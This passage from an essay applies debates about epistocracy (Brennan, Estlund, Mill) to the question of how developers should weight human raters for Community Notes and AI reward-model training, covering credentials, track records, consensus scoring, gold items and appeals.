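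One option Brennan lists is a quiz on basic political knowledge. Everyone could vote, but votes would be weighted by quiz score, perhaps with a statistical correction for income, race and sex. Brennan thinks the choice between democracy and epistocracy depends on which would work better and admits there isn't enough evidence to decide, because nobody has tried the most promising kinds of epistocracy.

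Brennan's argument seems stronger for raters than for voters. Someone who fails a screening test loses a chance at paid work but not a political right, and testing a few hundred raters is much easier than testing an electorate. If raters approve answers that recommend a lethal dose, users have a good complaint against the developer that relied on those raters.

Protecting users from incompetence is a better reason to set a minimum standard for raters than to give some raters much more weight than others among those who meet it. It is a poor reason to give one rater five times the influence of another if both can recognise a dangerous answer. The developer would need a different reason, such as evidence that the extra weight makes the results more accurate.

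Someone also has to write the test, and Estlund's objection applies here too. Reasonable people can agree on most of what a test about drug doses should contain, but a test of whether someone understands fairness would assume the answers that the raters are supposed to help find.

### Gathering information or counting votes

Goyal and colleagues propose giving more weight to Community Notes raters whose ratings track a note's estimated quality. They ask who has the right to decide which voices count more. They answer that they are gathering information rather than holding a vote, and that weighting information by demonstrated accuracy is standard practice.

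This is a good reply when the question has an answer that doesn't depend on what the raters think and the developer can measure accuracy without relying on the raters' consensus. Both conditions held for Hao and Duan's radio receivers, and nobody would say that ignoring a faulty receiver wronged it.

An opinion poll does not meet the first condition. Suppose 70 people in 100 support a policy, and the pollster gives each of the other 30 a weight of 0.6 because they disagree with the majority. The poll would show about 20% opposition instead of 30%, because the pollster treated dissent as error.

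Community Notes is somewhere in between. Whether a note describes its source correctly is a question of fact, but whether it is helpful also depends on tone and relevance. The second condition doesn't hold, because the "demonstrated accuracy" in Goyal and colleagues' method is agreement with quality scores that come from the ratings themselves. They acknowledge that there is no ground truth for a note's quality, and that anyone who tried to supply one would be criticized by one or both political camps. That is a reason to doubt that accuracy alone is enough to decide whose voice should count more.

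Whether raters advise or decide also depends on how their ratings are used. A government can weigh scientists' advice against other considerations, and voters can hold the government responsible. On Community Notes, the score determines which notes appear, and in AI training the combined ratings are used directly to train the reward model. If nobody reviews the result, giving a rater less weight reduces their share of the decision, whatever the developer calls the process.

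Goyal and colleagues say their method does not simply reward conformity, because it first sets aside each rater's political viewpoint. But the method still gives more weight to an expert who spots a flaw that others miss only if the consensus eventually moves towards that expert's view, as Goyal and colleagues assume it will.

Suppose an expert correctly rates 200 notes, and the crowd's consensus is wrong about 40 of them. If every note's estimated quality is either 0.5 or −0.5, and the expert's ratings respond to true quality with normal strength, the settings in Goyal and colleagues' paper give the expert a weight of about 0.62. A rater who makes all 40 of the crowd's mistakes has a weight of 1. The expert's weight rises to 0.81 if the crowd later corrects half of its mistakes, and stays at 0.62 if it never corrects any.

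When an expert disagrees with the consensus, only something outside it can show that the expert was right, such as a retraction, a court ruling or a reviewer with the power to overrule the score. The developer has to decide which outside sources count, and others can reasonably ask why they should trust those sources. On a matter of taste, nothing may be able to show that the dissenter was right, so the fair course is to record the dissent without reducing its weight.

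### Fairness to raters

Estlund reports that Mill wanted differences in influence to rest "on grounds which he can comprehend", where "he" is the person with less influence. Credentials do well by this standard because anyone can understand a rule that a licensed physician's rating counts double, although few outsiders know what the licence requires or why the number is two.

A track record can be more transparent than a credential on paper but harder to follow in practice. A determined Community Notes rater can recalculate the scores from the public data, but can't know in advance how a rating will affect their own score, because that depends on what other people do. Developers who use gold items have to keep them secret while they are in use, but can still publish the formula and the cutoff, and release old items with the reasons for the answers.

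An appeal needs something for the reviewer to check. If the developer has overlooked a rater's licence, the rater can settle the appeal by producing it. But a capable person without a licence has no case under a rule that requires one, however good their ratings are. Someone who fails a gold item, which is a test question with a preset answer, can argue that the answer is wrong.

Consensus scoring makes appeals harder. If a rater is faulted only because others disagreed, the others' answers can't show whether the rater was wrong. The reviewer has to judge the item on its merits, which consensus scoring was meant to avoid. A rater hired to extend the developer's judgement has even fewer grounds for appeal. They can show that the instructions were unclear or that the developer contradicted itself, but not that its preference was wrong.

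Mill also thought that a privilege could be fair if it was open to anyone who met the conditions. A medical degree is formally open in this way, but it takes years and a good deal of money, which many capable people don't have. A track record usually costs less to earn, but a newcomer may have to work for weeks with little influence, which is easier for people who don't depend on the pay.

Estlund's worry about hidden biases applies to track records as well as degrees. People who rate thousands of notes without pay probably have more free time than most, and perhaps stronger political feelings. A developer that gives extra weight to raters with long records may also be favoring those traits. It can reduce the problem by scoring raters on the share of items they get right and by paying newcomers for a trial.

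Track records have the clearest advantage over credentials when a rater starts to make mistakes. If the developer checks ratings against known outcomes, a careless physician's score will fall within a few dozen items. The physician will probably keep their licence, because medical boards are unlikely to withdraw one over bad chatbot ratings. A developer that relies on credentials therefore needs its own way to remove raters. Raters who lose influence also need a way to regain it, and Goyal and colleagues suggest letting old ratings count for less over time, partly to give people who improve a "path to redemption".

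Under consensus scoring, though, established raters can all make the same mistake without penalty. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, warns that promoting evaluators for past performance can concentrate power among those already established. The risk is greatest if the raters with the best scores also write the gold items and hear the appeals, because they would then control every way of showing that they were wrong. A developer could give those jobs to people outside the rating pool, or choose reviewers by lot from everyone who meets a basic standard.
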